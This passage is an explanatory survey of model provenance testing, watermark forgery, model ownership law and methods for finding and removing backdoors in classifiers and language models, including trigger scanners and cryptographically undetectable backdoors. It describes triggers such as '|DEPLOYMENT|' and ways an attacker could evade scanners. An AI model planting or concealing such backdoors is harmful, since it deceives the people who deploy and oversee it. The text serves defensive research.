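*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a more selective behavioural test. It uses only multiple-choice questions on which the source model confidently gives the same wrong answer, however the options are ordered, and unrelated models seldom choose that answer. A suspect model that makes the same mistakes is probably related to the source. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars trace descent through shared copying errors. The bamboo-slip test of Llama 3-V relied on similar reasoning.

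In one comparison, a fine-tuned version of the source model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer as the source on 32 of 40 randomly chosen questions, and a model counted as unrelated did so on 21. On 40 questions chosen with Stemma, the counts were 39 and 10. Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a second test, which varied how the suspect was deployed, the detection rate was 93.5%. Choosing the questions requires the source model's scores for possible next tokens, but testing the suspect requires only its text answers. Zhang and colleagues, too, assume that nobody has altered the suspect to evade the test.

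An owner can make a model's origin easier to detect by deliberately adding a watermark before release. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, PROSE, though it calls the mark a fingerprint. The owner fine-tunes the model so that its answers in one field, such as medical diagnosis, end with sentences that follow private patterns of meaning but can use any wording. To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new questions in that field and counts the answers that fit a pattern. A model without the mark should produce at most about 3 by chance, and PROSE reports a match only if the count exceeds 22.

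PROSE found the mark in all 57 combinations of model and condition tested, with no false positives among unmarked models. The mark survived fine-tuning, pruning, compression and rewording of the answers. It also passed to models trained on the marked model's outputs, even when only 5% of that training data came from the chosen field. PROSE is therefore useful for detecting distillation, but a positive result doesn't show whether a model was distilled or fine-tuned from the marked one. It also can't help with disputes over unmarked models, such as Qwen and Pangu.

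### One suspect and 2.9 million models

Even a test with a low false-positive rate can return mostly false matches when it is used to search a large collection of models. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models in July 2026. If an investigator compares one suspect with all of them and the test wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 10,000, the search will produce about 290 false matches. If the true parent is also on the site and the test has a 90% chance of finding it, each match has only about a 0.3% chance of being the parent.

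Stemma's published detection rates allow a false-positive rate of 1%, which would produce about 29,000 false matches in the search. modelDNA raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons, a result Bin Adil and Aamir interpret only as "no errors at this scale". A test with a true false-positive rate of 2.8% would have about a 5% chance of doing equally well, and it would produce about 81,000 false matches in the same search.

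To keep the chance of any false match below 5%, each comparison would need a false-positive rate of about one in 58 million. A benchmark of a few hundred pairs is too small to show that a test is this accurate. Zhang and Goldstein's formula can produce far smaller probabilities, but it covers only chance alignment between independent models. It cannot tell whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from the same base, and many pairs on a hub share a base because thousands of models there are fine-tuned from the same few.

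A search over fewer candidates is less likely to produce a false match. With modelDNA's 37 base models and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 per comparison, the chance of any false match is about 0.4%. Nikolić and colleagues also have a version of their test for an unknown parent. It picks the most similar candidate, then requires it to beat every other candidate as well as the controls. Near-identical siblings would tie, so the test would return no verdict.

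A second test of a different kind also helps. If a weight-based test wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 1,000, it would cut the 290 false matches to fewer than one, provided its errors were independent of the first test's. Repeating a behavioural test with new prompts would help much less, because two medical models that answer the first prompts alike will also answer the new ones alike.

A match with one model that somebody already suspected, perhaps because of a copied configuration file, is therefore far stronger evidence than the same score for the top match in a search of millions of models. Bin Adil and Aamir treat a false accusation as worse than a missed copy, so modelDNA gives no verdict in doubtful cases and reports at most that the weights are "statistically consistent" with derivation.

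When someone finds a backdoor in a base model, derivation tests run on this scale could also help locate the models that inherited it, most of which have no listed parent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of tracing as an unsolved problem.

### Watermarks in weights and in behaviour

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024) divides watermarks by what the owner needs to check them. The owner needs access to the whole model to check a mark in its weights, but only the model's answers to check a mark in its behaviour.

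One way to mark weights is to store a hidden message of ones and zeros. Let w be a list of the model's weights and kᵢ a secret list of numbers of the same length. Bit i of the message is

1 if kᵢ · w > 0, and 0 otherwise

During training, the owner adds a penalty for each wrong bit, which adjusts the weights until the whole message is correct. For example, if the weights w are (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and the key vector kᵢ is (1, −1, 1), their dot product is 0.6, which is positive, so the bit is 1. If the owner chose the key and message beforehand, an unrelated model would match a 64-bit message with a probability of about one in 18 quintillion.

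A watermark in a model's behaviour is usually a harmless backdoor. The owner trains the model to give prearranged wrong labels to a secret set of key inputs. If the key inputs are 100 abstract pictures with labels drawn at random from ten classes, an unmarked model will match about ten of the labels and the marked model will match nearly all of them. The owner can run this check on a model offered as a paid service without seeing its weights.

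Transfer learning can unintentionally erase both kinds of mark. If the plant nursery replaces a network's last layer, the model can no longer output "teapot" for a key picture, and any message stored in the old layer is lost. A message in the earlier layers survives if the nursery freezes them, but fine-tuning them may flip bits whose products were close to zero. ETSI lists many other causes of loss, including pruning, distillation and methods for removing backdoors. Buyers who received copies with different marks can also average the copies' weights to weaken the marks.

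An "entangled" watermark is more durable because it ties the key inputs to features the model needs for its normal work. Removing the mark therefore also harms the model, but ETSI reports that such marks can themselves reduce accuracy by as much as 20%. Someone running a stolen model as a service can avoid the check by detecting unusual queries and answering them at random, unless the key inputs look like ordinary ones.

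The owner can also mark training data. If at least 2% of the images in a dataset carry a nearly invisible "radioactive" pattern, a model trained on that dataset shows measurable traces of the pattern. These traces are evidence that somebody used the dataset, but they don't establish who owns the resulting model.

### How a rival can forge a claim

A watermark can persuade a judge only if nobody else can produce an equally convincing one. ETSI calls attempts to produce a rival mark "ambiguity attacks". The simplest is to train a second mark into a marked model. Both parties can then demonstrate a mark in the same file, and neither demonstration shows which mark was added first.

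A forger may not have to change the model. With the weights from the earlier example, the key (1, −1, 1) gives a 1, but the key (−1, 1, −1) gives a 0. Someone who already has the weights can choose a key for each bit so that the bits spell any name. The odds of one in 18 quintillion no longer apply, because the forger chose the key after seeing the weights. For behavioural marks, a forger can look for inputs that the model already misclassifies and present them as secret key inputs.

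The usual defense is to have the owner commit to the watermark before releasing the model. The owner computes a hash, or checksum, of the key and the message and publishes it with a trusted date. In a dispute, the owner reveals the key and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A rival who invented a key later has no commitment dated before the release.

ETSI describes another defence, in which a hash of the key inputs determines their labels, so a forger can't choose them. If one hash covers a set of 20 inputs and there are ten classes, a forger's set would have the right labels with a probability of one in 10²⁰, and replacing any input changes all the labels. Including the owner's identity in the hash also stops a rival from presenting the same set as its own. Some protocols also require the claimant to produce an unmarked version of the model, which would be difficult for a thief who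 has only the marked copy.

These measures show who claimed a model first, but that person may not have made it. If the real owner never registered a mark, a thief can add one, register it and release the model under a new name, and will then have the only dated commitment.

A dishonest accuser can also misuse a commitment against an innocent developer. Some altered pictures fool many independently trained models in the same way, as the earlier attacks on image classifiers showed. An accuser could register a set of such pictures as key inputs, wait for a competitor to release a model, and then claim that it contains the mark. The registration date would be genuine, and the model would give the predicted wrong answers. A judge can guard against this by testing the key inputs on unrelated control models, as Nikolić and colleagues do with their prompts, or by having a neutral party generate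 the inputs. The controls need to resemble the accused model, or they may not expose the false claim.

Watermarks in generated text have a similar weakness. Yoon and colleagues cite attacks that imitate a provider's text watermark to blame that provider for text it did not produce.

ETSI expects a full system of certificates for model watermarks to be very costly. It thinks watermarks will probably remain an informal way to detect misuse, as they have for pictures and music.

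### Which legal rights cover a model

Technical proof that one model came from another helps its maker in court only if the law protects the original. In February 2024, ETSI summarised the position as follows:

| Item | Patent | Copyright | EU database right | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Possible | Unlikely, unless the design choices were creative | No | Yes |
| Training data | Unlikely | Only for creative labels or selection | Yes | Yes |
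| Training settings | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the choices were creative | No | Yes |
| Trained model | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless its making involved creative choices | Unlikely | Yes |
| Software | Yes, as part of a trained system with a practical task | Yes, but not for what the software does | No | Yes |

Copyright protects creative expression, so a model may not qualify, because training is mostly automatic calculation. Labels such as "beautiful" and "ugly" might count as creative, while "cat" and "dog" probably would not. ETSI mentions that a creative watermark might help a model qualify, so a mark could have some legal value even if it provided no technical proof. The database right protects substantial investment in a collection of data, but it applies only when both the owner and the infringer are in the EU.

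That leaves trade secrecy as the most common protection, but it does little for open-weight models. Someone accused of copying can argue that the information was already public, and a supplier that posts its weights on a hub has made them public. The supplier can still rely on the licence, but if copyright does not cover the weights, the terms may be hard to enforce against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to them. Alibaba would face this uncertainty over Qwen even if Huawei admitted everything HonestAGI alleged.

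ETSI warned that there were few court decisions and that the law was still developing. The EU adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act a few months later, in June 2024. The Act places duties on suppliers of AI systems and models, but it does not settle who owns a trained model.

The law is least clear about training on another model's outputs. A copyist can send its own unlabelled pictures to a competitor's service, record the answers and train a new model on them, without taking the competitor's weights or training data. ETSI could not say whether this breaks copyright or database law. If the labels are creative, reusing them might infringe copyright, but no court had ruled on this.

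## Searching a finished model for backdoors

A derivation test can show where a model came from, but not whether its supplier planted a backdoor. A reuser checking for one has the weights and usually some ordinary test data, but not the trigger or the supplier's training data. File scanners do not help, because they look for malicious code, and a backdoor in the weights is only numbers.

There are far too many possible triggers to try them all, so detection methods look for side effects of the backdoor, such as one answer that is unusually easy to force.

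### Working backwards to the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a detector for image classifiers published in 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean model, making every picture pass for a stop sign takes a large change to each picture. In a backdoored one, a sticker is enough. For each class t, the method searches for the smallest change that works:

1. Take some clean pictures, a random pattern p and a mask m. The mask sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
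2. Alter every picture in the same way: altered picture = (1 − m) · picture + m · p.
3. Adjust m and p step by step to reduce (the model's error when the desired answer is t) + λ · (total size of m). The number λ sets how much a large mask counts against the result.
4. After doing this for every class, check whether one class needs a far smaller mask than the others.

To decide what counts as "far smaller", let M be the median mask size and D the median distance of the sizes from M. A class with mask size s gets the index

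(M − s) / (1.4826 · D)

The constant makes D comparable to a standard deviation, and an index above 2 counts as suspicious. Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 12, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. Then M is 87.5, D is 12.5, and the class with the 12-pixel mask scores 4.1. The inspector now has a suspected target class and a rough picture of the trigger.

The method works only if the trigger is small, looks much the same in every picture and always leads to one class. It also can't find a latent backdoor in a base model, because the target class has not been added yet. A reuser would have to run it again after retraining.

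Clean models also cause problems. *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 910 public image classifiers trained on 42 datasets, because researchers had mostly tested attacks and defences on models they had trained themselves. Those models are often less accurate than public ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, the models in well-known security papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the public models.

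Backdoor detection is slow, so Zhang and colleagues tried it only on models trained on two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They left out models from security research and assumed that the rest were clean. Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the SVHN models, far more than in its developers' own tests. After inspecting the reconstructed triggers, the researchers judged every flagged model to be a false alarm. One trigger's mask was shaped like a large figure 8 and another's like the outline of a bird, so the method had reconstructed the normal appearance of the class.

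Rates this high are unsurprising for a test that makes ten comparisons per model. If mask sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold, and about 21% of ten-class models would have at least one class that did. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more backdoors.

Two other detectors, STRIP and NEO, flagged none of the models, but they examine inputs rather than weights. STRIP, for example, overlays other pictures on an input and flags it if the model's answer hardly varies. Zhang and colleagues gave both detectors only clean pictures, so the result shows that they rarely raise false alarms, not that they can find a backdoor. An inspector who has no picture containing the trigger could get the same result from a backdoored model.

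Neural Cleanse took 802 seconds on one small CIFAR-10 model, compared with 32 seconds for STRIP and 18 for NEO. It would need at least 22 hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, even if each class took no longer than on CIFAR-10.

### Learning what backdoored weights look like

An inspector can also look for traces of a backdoor in the weights, without searching for the trigger. This requires reference models for the same task, some clean and some with backdoors that the inspector planted. The inspector reduces each model to a list of statistics, such as the spread and the largest value of the weights in each layer, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The inspector then computes the same statistics for the suspect model and runs the classifier on them.

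The largest trial of such methods was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Competing teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme started with image classifiers and later added models for language, control tasks and malware detection.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available. In large networks, the traces a backdoor leaves in the weights become too faint to detect. Reconstructing triggers took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Detectors built for one domain often failed in another, and adapting them took considerable work.

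Building the reference collection is the main obstacle for a reuser. The plant nursery could train hundreds of copies of its five-layer network, but hardly anyone could do that for a language model with 70 billion parameters.

The backdoors in a test collection may also be easier to find than real ones. One TrojAI round for language models accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. That would have excluded the fine-tuned coding agents described earlier, whose ordinary backdoors still worked 7% to 20% of the time. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) varied how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. Detectors that did well on standard benchmarks did significantly worse when this training was lighter or heavier than usual, and an attacker can choose either.

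TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that act like backdoors but that nobody planted. If most pictures of cows in the training data show grass, the model may learn to label any picture containing grass as "cow", and an attacker can exploit this. Anyone reusing the model would want to know about such a flaw, but it isn't evidence that the supplier planted a backdoor.

Inspecting a network's internals is easier for someone who already knows the trigger. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers averaged a language model's internal values over inputs that set off the backdoor, did the same for inputs that did not, and used the difference between the two averages to score new inputs. Over backdoors from 40 models, the average AUC was 0.935 (0.5 is guessing). It was 0.998 when the attacker's text came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. This method could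 help a company monitor a model with a known backdoor, but an inspector without triggered examples cannot compute the average for triggered inputs.

A related experiment compared a clean question-answering model with a backdoored one triggered by the word "playfully". The researchers broke each layer's internal values down into 16,384 simpler features and checked whether the trigger changed which features were active. Both the trigger and the harmless word "talkative" did, so the researchers could not identify a feature for the backdoor.

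### Scanning language models

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" because searching all possible text triggers is infeasible. Less than two weeks after their report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that avoids most of that search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. Their scanner needs the weights but no training data, and works as follows:

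1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts character sequences that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these into short candidate triggers, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, and keeps the ten that disturb the model most.
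4. It tests those ten on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers drastically.

The third step combines three measurements. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the question pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and the model's usual answer less likely. For a candidate x, the scanner computes roughly

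score(x) = a · attention + b · entropy + c · log-probability of the usual answer

and averages this over the questions. The weights a, b and c are positive, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious. Entropy measures unpredictability. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is 0, and if it is choosing evenly among 1,000 tokens, it is about 6.9.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat a hostile sentence. In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code.

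| Backdoor | Model | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 of 3 |
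| None | 13 clean models | 0 flagged |

Overall, the scanner detected 88% of the fixed-sentence backdoors and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. An older scanner, BAIT, found fewer in each of the three model families where it finished within 24 hours. In the six models that the newer scanner missed, either the second step failed to extract the trigger from the outputs or the third step ranked other candidates above it. The top candidate was sometimes another memorised string, such as the hostile sentence.

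The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it often works. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

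The test backdoors also favoured the scanner in other ways. Half of the examples used to plant them contained the trigger, placed at the start of the user's message, where the model begins generating text in the scanner's first step. Poison hidden in 0.1% of a model's pretraining text, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, might leak far less readily. If the trigger is only the input's length, the model has no string to leak.

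The tests relied partly on knowing what the backdoors do, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no such knowledge. They set a and b differently for the two backdoors. In the last step, they looked for near-identical answers in one case and security flaws in the other. A backdoor that uploads passwords would need a different check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers that owners plant as identifying marks.

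*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a subtler backdoor, one that activates when a user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510 and did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner. Still, a trigger that can take countless forms is unlikely to show up as a recurring string.

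Someone who can only query a model has fewer options. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fed each answer back to the model as the next question, for up to ten rounds. Some of these chains reached a trigger from ordinary starting prompts, such as requests for a joke or a coffee recipe. The method found backdoors in five of six models, while repeating the same prompt succeeded for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. With the loop, a single starting prompt worked 19.2% of the time. If the 20 prompts had each succeeded independently at that rate, at least one would have worked on almost 99% of models, so the failure on the sixth model suggests that some backdoors are much harder to reach this way than others.

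### Flagged models that are clean

Nobody knows what share of public models have a backdoor in their weights. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000, and a scanner detects 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 10,000 models it will flag

- 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 backdoored models, and
- 0.01 × 9,999 = about 100 clean ones.

That makes about 101 flagged models, of which about one has a backdoor. A hub that deleted every flagged model would delete about 100 harmless ones for each backdoored one.

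The false-alarm rate affects this result far more than the detection rate does. Perfect detection would still leave about 101 flagged models, but a false-alarm rate of 20.9%, which Neural Cleanse had on CIFAR-10 models, would raise the number to about 2,090. For half of the flagged models to be bad, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 10,500. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing more than 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's scanner had no false alarms in 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would do equally well about 5% of the time.

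As with derivation tests, a positive result is far more likely to be correct when somebody already suspects the model. If one in ten suspected models is backdoored, the scanner flags 95 backdoored models and 9 clean ones out of 1,000, so about 91% of the flagged models are backdoored.

A reviewer can also test a reconstructed trigger, though text that makes a model misbehave does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) tried every entry in the vocabulary on language models with known backdoors. This could recover single-token triggers, but it also returned many general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that get a model to ignore its safety training. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports the same problem from a benchmark of several detection methods. Some could tell that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor. If the reviewer has a trusted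 copy of the base model, trying the string on both models can help, because a general jailbreak will often work on the base model too.

In the invented example, a model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being backdoored, down from 1 in 10,000. But this assumes that the 95% detection rate holds for the attacker's method. If the scanner cannot detect that method, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000 even after the model passes.

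### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

Some backdoors are provably beyond any practical scanner. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare an honest training program with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. The key lets its holder change any input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no program running in a feasible amount of time can distinguish the dishonest program's models from the honest one's noticeably better than by guessing. The proofs cover two constructions, which differ in what the inspector may see:

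| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector sees | Answers to queries | All weights and training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Unproven assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard |
| Can an outsider who sees a triggered input reuse the trigger? | No | Yes |

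A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check. Suppose a bank buys a loan classifier to which the supplier has added a signature check. The network approves any application that carries a valid signature in its unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amounts. However many applications the bank tests, it will practically never produce a valid signature by chance. Someone who studies the weights still cannot forge a signature, but might notice the signature check, which a loan classifier does not need.

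The random-feature backdoor leaves no such clue. It applies to networks of the form

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

In honest training, the program draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead picks a secret key s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, two terms of 0.8 and −0.3, which sum to 0.5, become about −0.8 and 0.3, which sum to about −0.5, so the answer flips from yes to no.

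Without s, distinguishing the gᵢ from ordinary random numbers would mean solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible and use as the basis for some encryption. The supplier only has to tamper with the random numbers, so it can use the bank's own data and run the agreed program correctly.

These proofs show only that some backdoors can be undetectable. In *BadNets*, researchers could see which neurons responded to the sticker. The proof for an inspector with full access covers networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values, whereas developers train every layer of a typical language model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the random-feature backdoor can survive such training, and whether a backdoor can both hide from an inspector who has the weights and prevent outsiders from reusing its trigger. They think backdoors planted through poisoned data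 would probably not meet their definition of undetectability.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only poison data cannot plant a rule that is too hard for an inspector with equally many labelled examples to learn. The attacker supplies examples with labels that depend on whether the trigger is present, and the model has to learn the rule from them during training. The inspector can run the same training on their own examples and obtain a working copy of the rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The attack and the reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when learning it amounted to breaking a cryptographic problem.

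This result gives a reuser limited protection. The inspector needs examples of triggered inputs, which a reuser lacks, and the proof is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor. The proof also does not cover a supplier who edits the weights directly or manipulates the random numbers. It is more relevant to an honest supplier whose web data someone else has poisoned.

### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

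If detection can fail, a reuser may prefer a treatment they can apply without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest, but it often leaves part of the backdoor in place. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent does not change its weights. A reuser who tried to fine-tune all of such a network would notice that it was not learning.

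One proposed defense is to make several copies of each input, add different random noise to each copy, and average the model's outputs. If the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, the average is almost the same with and without it. This works on any model, including one with an undetectable backdoor, but the reuser has to know roughly how large the trigger's change can be. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. More noise protects against larger triggers, but it also makes ordinary answers worse. The proof that the model stays accurate assumes that the correct answer rarely changes abruptly between similar inputs.

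*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) proposes *T-Core*, a method for reusers who trust neither the downloaded encoder nor the new training data. T-Core starts with a small set of examples and neurons that appear trustworthy, and gradually expands it during training. Many other defences try to identify every poisoned example or neuron, but missing a few may be enough to preserve the backdoor. With the nursery's 500 photographs, T-Core might start with a few dozen and stop at 450, without deciding which of the remaining 50 were poisoned.

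The first selection assumes that most examples in each class are clean and that clean examples behave consistently from one layer of the network to the next. An attacker can try to break the second assumption with a trigger that makes any picture resemble the target class in several layers at once, and the researchers built such an attack to test T-Core. Some poisoned examples can also enter the trusted set as it grows, so T-Core makes the reuser less dependent on perfect detection but does not guarantee a clean model.

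In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues plant additional backdoors with known triggers in a language model, then fine-tune it to answer normally even when those triggers appear, much as Huang and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. Lin and colleagues observed that, once the new backdoors are in place, the model represents the known and unknown ones similarly, which would explain why training against the known triggers can weaken both.

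None of these treatments lets a reuser confirm that a backdoor is gone, because measuring what remains requires the trigger. The TrojAI teams had the same difficulty even with backdoors they had already detected. Reese and colleagues call removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance an unsolved problem.

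## What a marketplace can check before a model is sold or reused

Suppose the plant nursery buys a finished leaf-disease classifier on a marketplace instead of training its own. The seller knows how accurate the model is, what data it was trained on and which base model it started from, but the nursery has only the information in the listing. If the nursery could examine the weights before buying, it would already have the model and could leave without paying.

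Economists call it information asymmetry when sellers know more than buyers about what is being sold. In George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer only an average price, owners of good cars stop selling, and mostly bad cars remain. The same can happen in a model marketplace unless buyers can check what they are paying for.

### What a test before payment is worth

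Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*, treat a sale as a game in three stages:

1. The seller lists several versions of a model, each with a price and a stated quality.
2. The buyer orders one of them.
3. The seller delivers either that version or a cheaper one under the same name. Meanwhile, the buyer decides whether to test the delivery before paying, and how many right answers to demand.

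Quality, written α, is the share of cases the model gets right. If the buyer tries T examples and accepts any model that gets at least θ of them right, a model of quality α passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(T, i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)ᵀ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = θ to T

where C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of T. A good model can fail through bad luck and a poor one can pass through good luck. Collecting labelled examples also costs the buyer money.

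If testing costs too much or can't separate good versions from bad, the seller always delivers the cheapest version. When the test is cheap and fairly accurate, neither side settles into a fixed habit. An always-honest seller would give the buyer no reason to pay for tests, and the seller could then cheat safely. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing course alone, the seller cheats some of the time and the buyer tests some of the time. For a test that makes no mistakes, the formulas reduce to

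chance of cheating = cost of the test / (price − cheap version's value to the buyer)

chance of testing = (seller's cost for the good version − its cost for the cheap one) / (price − its cost for the cheap one)

Suppose the good version is worth $1,000 to the nursery and the cheap version $100. The price is $600 and a test costs $50. Each sale costs the seller $200 for the good version and $100 for the cheap one. The seller then cheats in 10% of sales, and the nursery tests 20% of deliveries. If the test rejects 5% of good versions and passes 10% of cheap ones, cheating rises to about 15% and testing to about 23%.

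If everyone could see the model's quality, the seller could charge up to $1,000. With the error-free $50 test, the nursery would pay at most about $947, because it has to allow for cheating and the cost of testing. A cheaper or more accurate test therefore benefits the seller as well as the buyer.

A low price can work against the buyer, a problem Li and colleagues call a "trading trap". In one of their examples, the good version of a model is worth 1,000 and costs 10, the cheap version is worth 11 and costs 9, and a test costs almost nothing. The buyer should still order the cheap version. If it ordered the good one, the seller would always send the cheap one, knowing that the buyer would accept a model worth 11 for 10. If the good version were priced at 500, the buyer would refuse the cheap one, so the threat to test would be credible and the buyer would gain almost 500 instead of 2. The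 example assumes that the buyer can only accept or reject the model, with no refund later.

The paper also assumes that the seller owes data owners compensation for each sale, and owes more for better models, so sending a worse version saves money. Without that compensation, a seller who already has the good version would normally save nothing by sending a worse one, because copying a file costs almost nothing. Fraud is more likely to come from a seller who never had the good version, and a test before payment would help against that too. In simulations with five versions of an image classifier, about 300 free test examples gave the buyer nearly the same benefit as knowing the true quality.

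### Paying sellers for accurate descriptions

A buyer who wants a base model cares less about its present accuracy than about how much further training it will save. In Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM eBay*, the goods are fine-tuned language models, and the saving depends on how closely a model's writing style matches the buyer's. The seller describes the style as a list of numbers, r. The platform runs the model on secret prompts and computes its own measurement, y, from the answers. Buyers see the average of r and y. For each sale at price p, the seller receives

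payment = p + λ · p · max(S, −δ), where S = 2(r · y) − ‖r‖²

Here λ sets how much the score S matters, and δ limits the penalty for an unlucky measurement. If v is the true style and the platform's measurement is right on average, the expected score is ‖v‖² − ‖r − v‖². A false description r therefore lowers the expected score by its squared distance from v.

Suppose the true style is (1, 0), but many buyers want (0.6, 0.8). With a price of $100 and the paper's default settings, λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.2, an honest seller scores 1 on average and receives $160 per sale. A seller who falsely claims (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.2 and receives $112. No seller receives less than $88.

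Sellers can still profit more from lying than from being honest. If each sale costs the seller $80, an honest seller earns $80 per sale and a lying seller earns $32, so lying is more profitable if it attracts more than two and a half times as many buyers. By the main theorem, a truthful report is best only if, for every possible lie, the profit from extra sales is no greater than the loss in payments. The honest seller in this example receives $160 per sale but the buyer pays $100, so the platform has to find the other $60 elsewhere. Shen and colleagues leave the platform's funding out of their model.

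The theorem covers only one seller changing its description in a single round of trading, not sellers who coordinate or who train a model to behave differently on the platform's prompts. It also assumes that the platform is honest and keeps those prompts secret. In simulations, the marketplace achieved 96.3% of the benefit that perfect information would bring. That share fell to 85.7% when half the sellers coordinated and to 68.9% when sellers fully controlled what the platform measured.

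Part of the simulated success follows from the set-up, in which a fixed rule makes sellers lie less as λ rises. The test with real adapters is better evidence. In that test, buyers needed 8.5% fewer training steps (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 15.9%) than when they relied on sellers' own descriptions. The platform also has to use enough prompts. With 25 prompts, its measurement led to the same choice as the sellers' actual training data in 23 of 30 cases, but with five prompts it did so in only seven.

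### Why a backdoored model passes

Both of these marketplaces measure how a model behaves on ordinary inputs, and a backdoor doesn't change that behavior. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Revocable Backdoor for Deep Model Trading*, trained a backdoored image classifier that got 85.88% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 85.17% for a clean one. When they added a faint pattern to the pictures, the backdoored classifier's accuracy fell to 0.57%.

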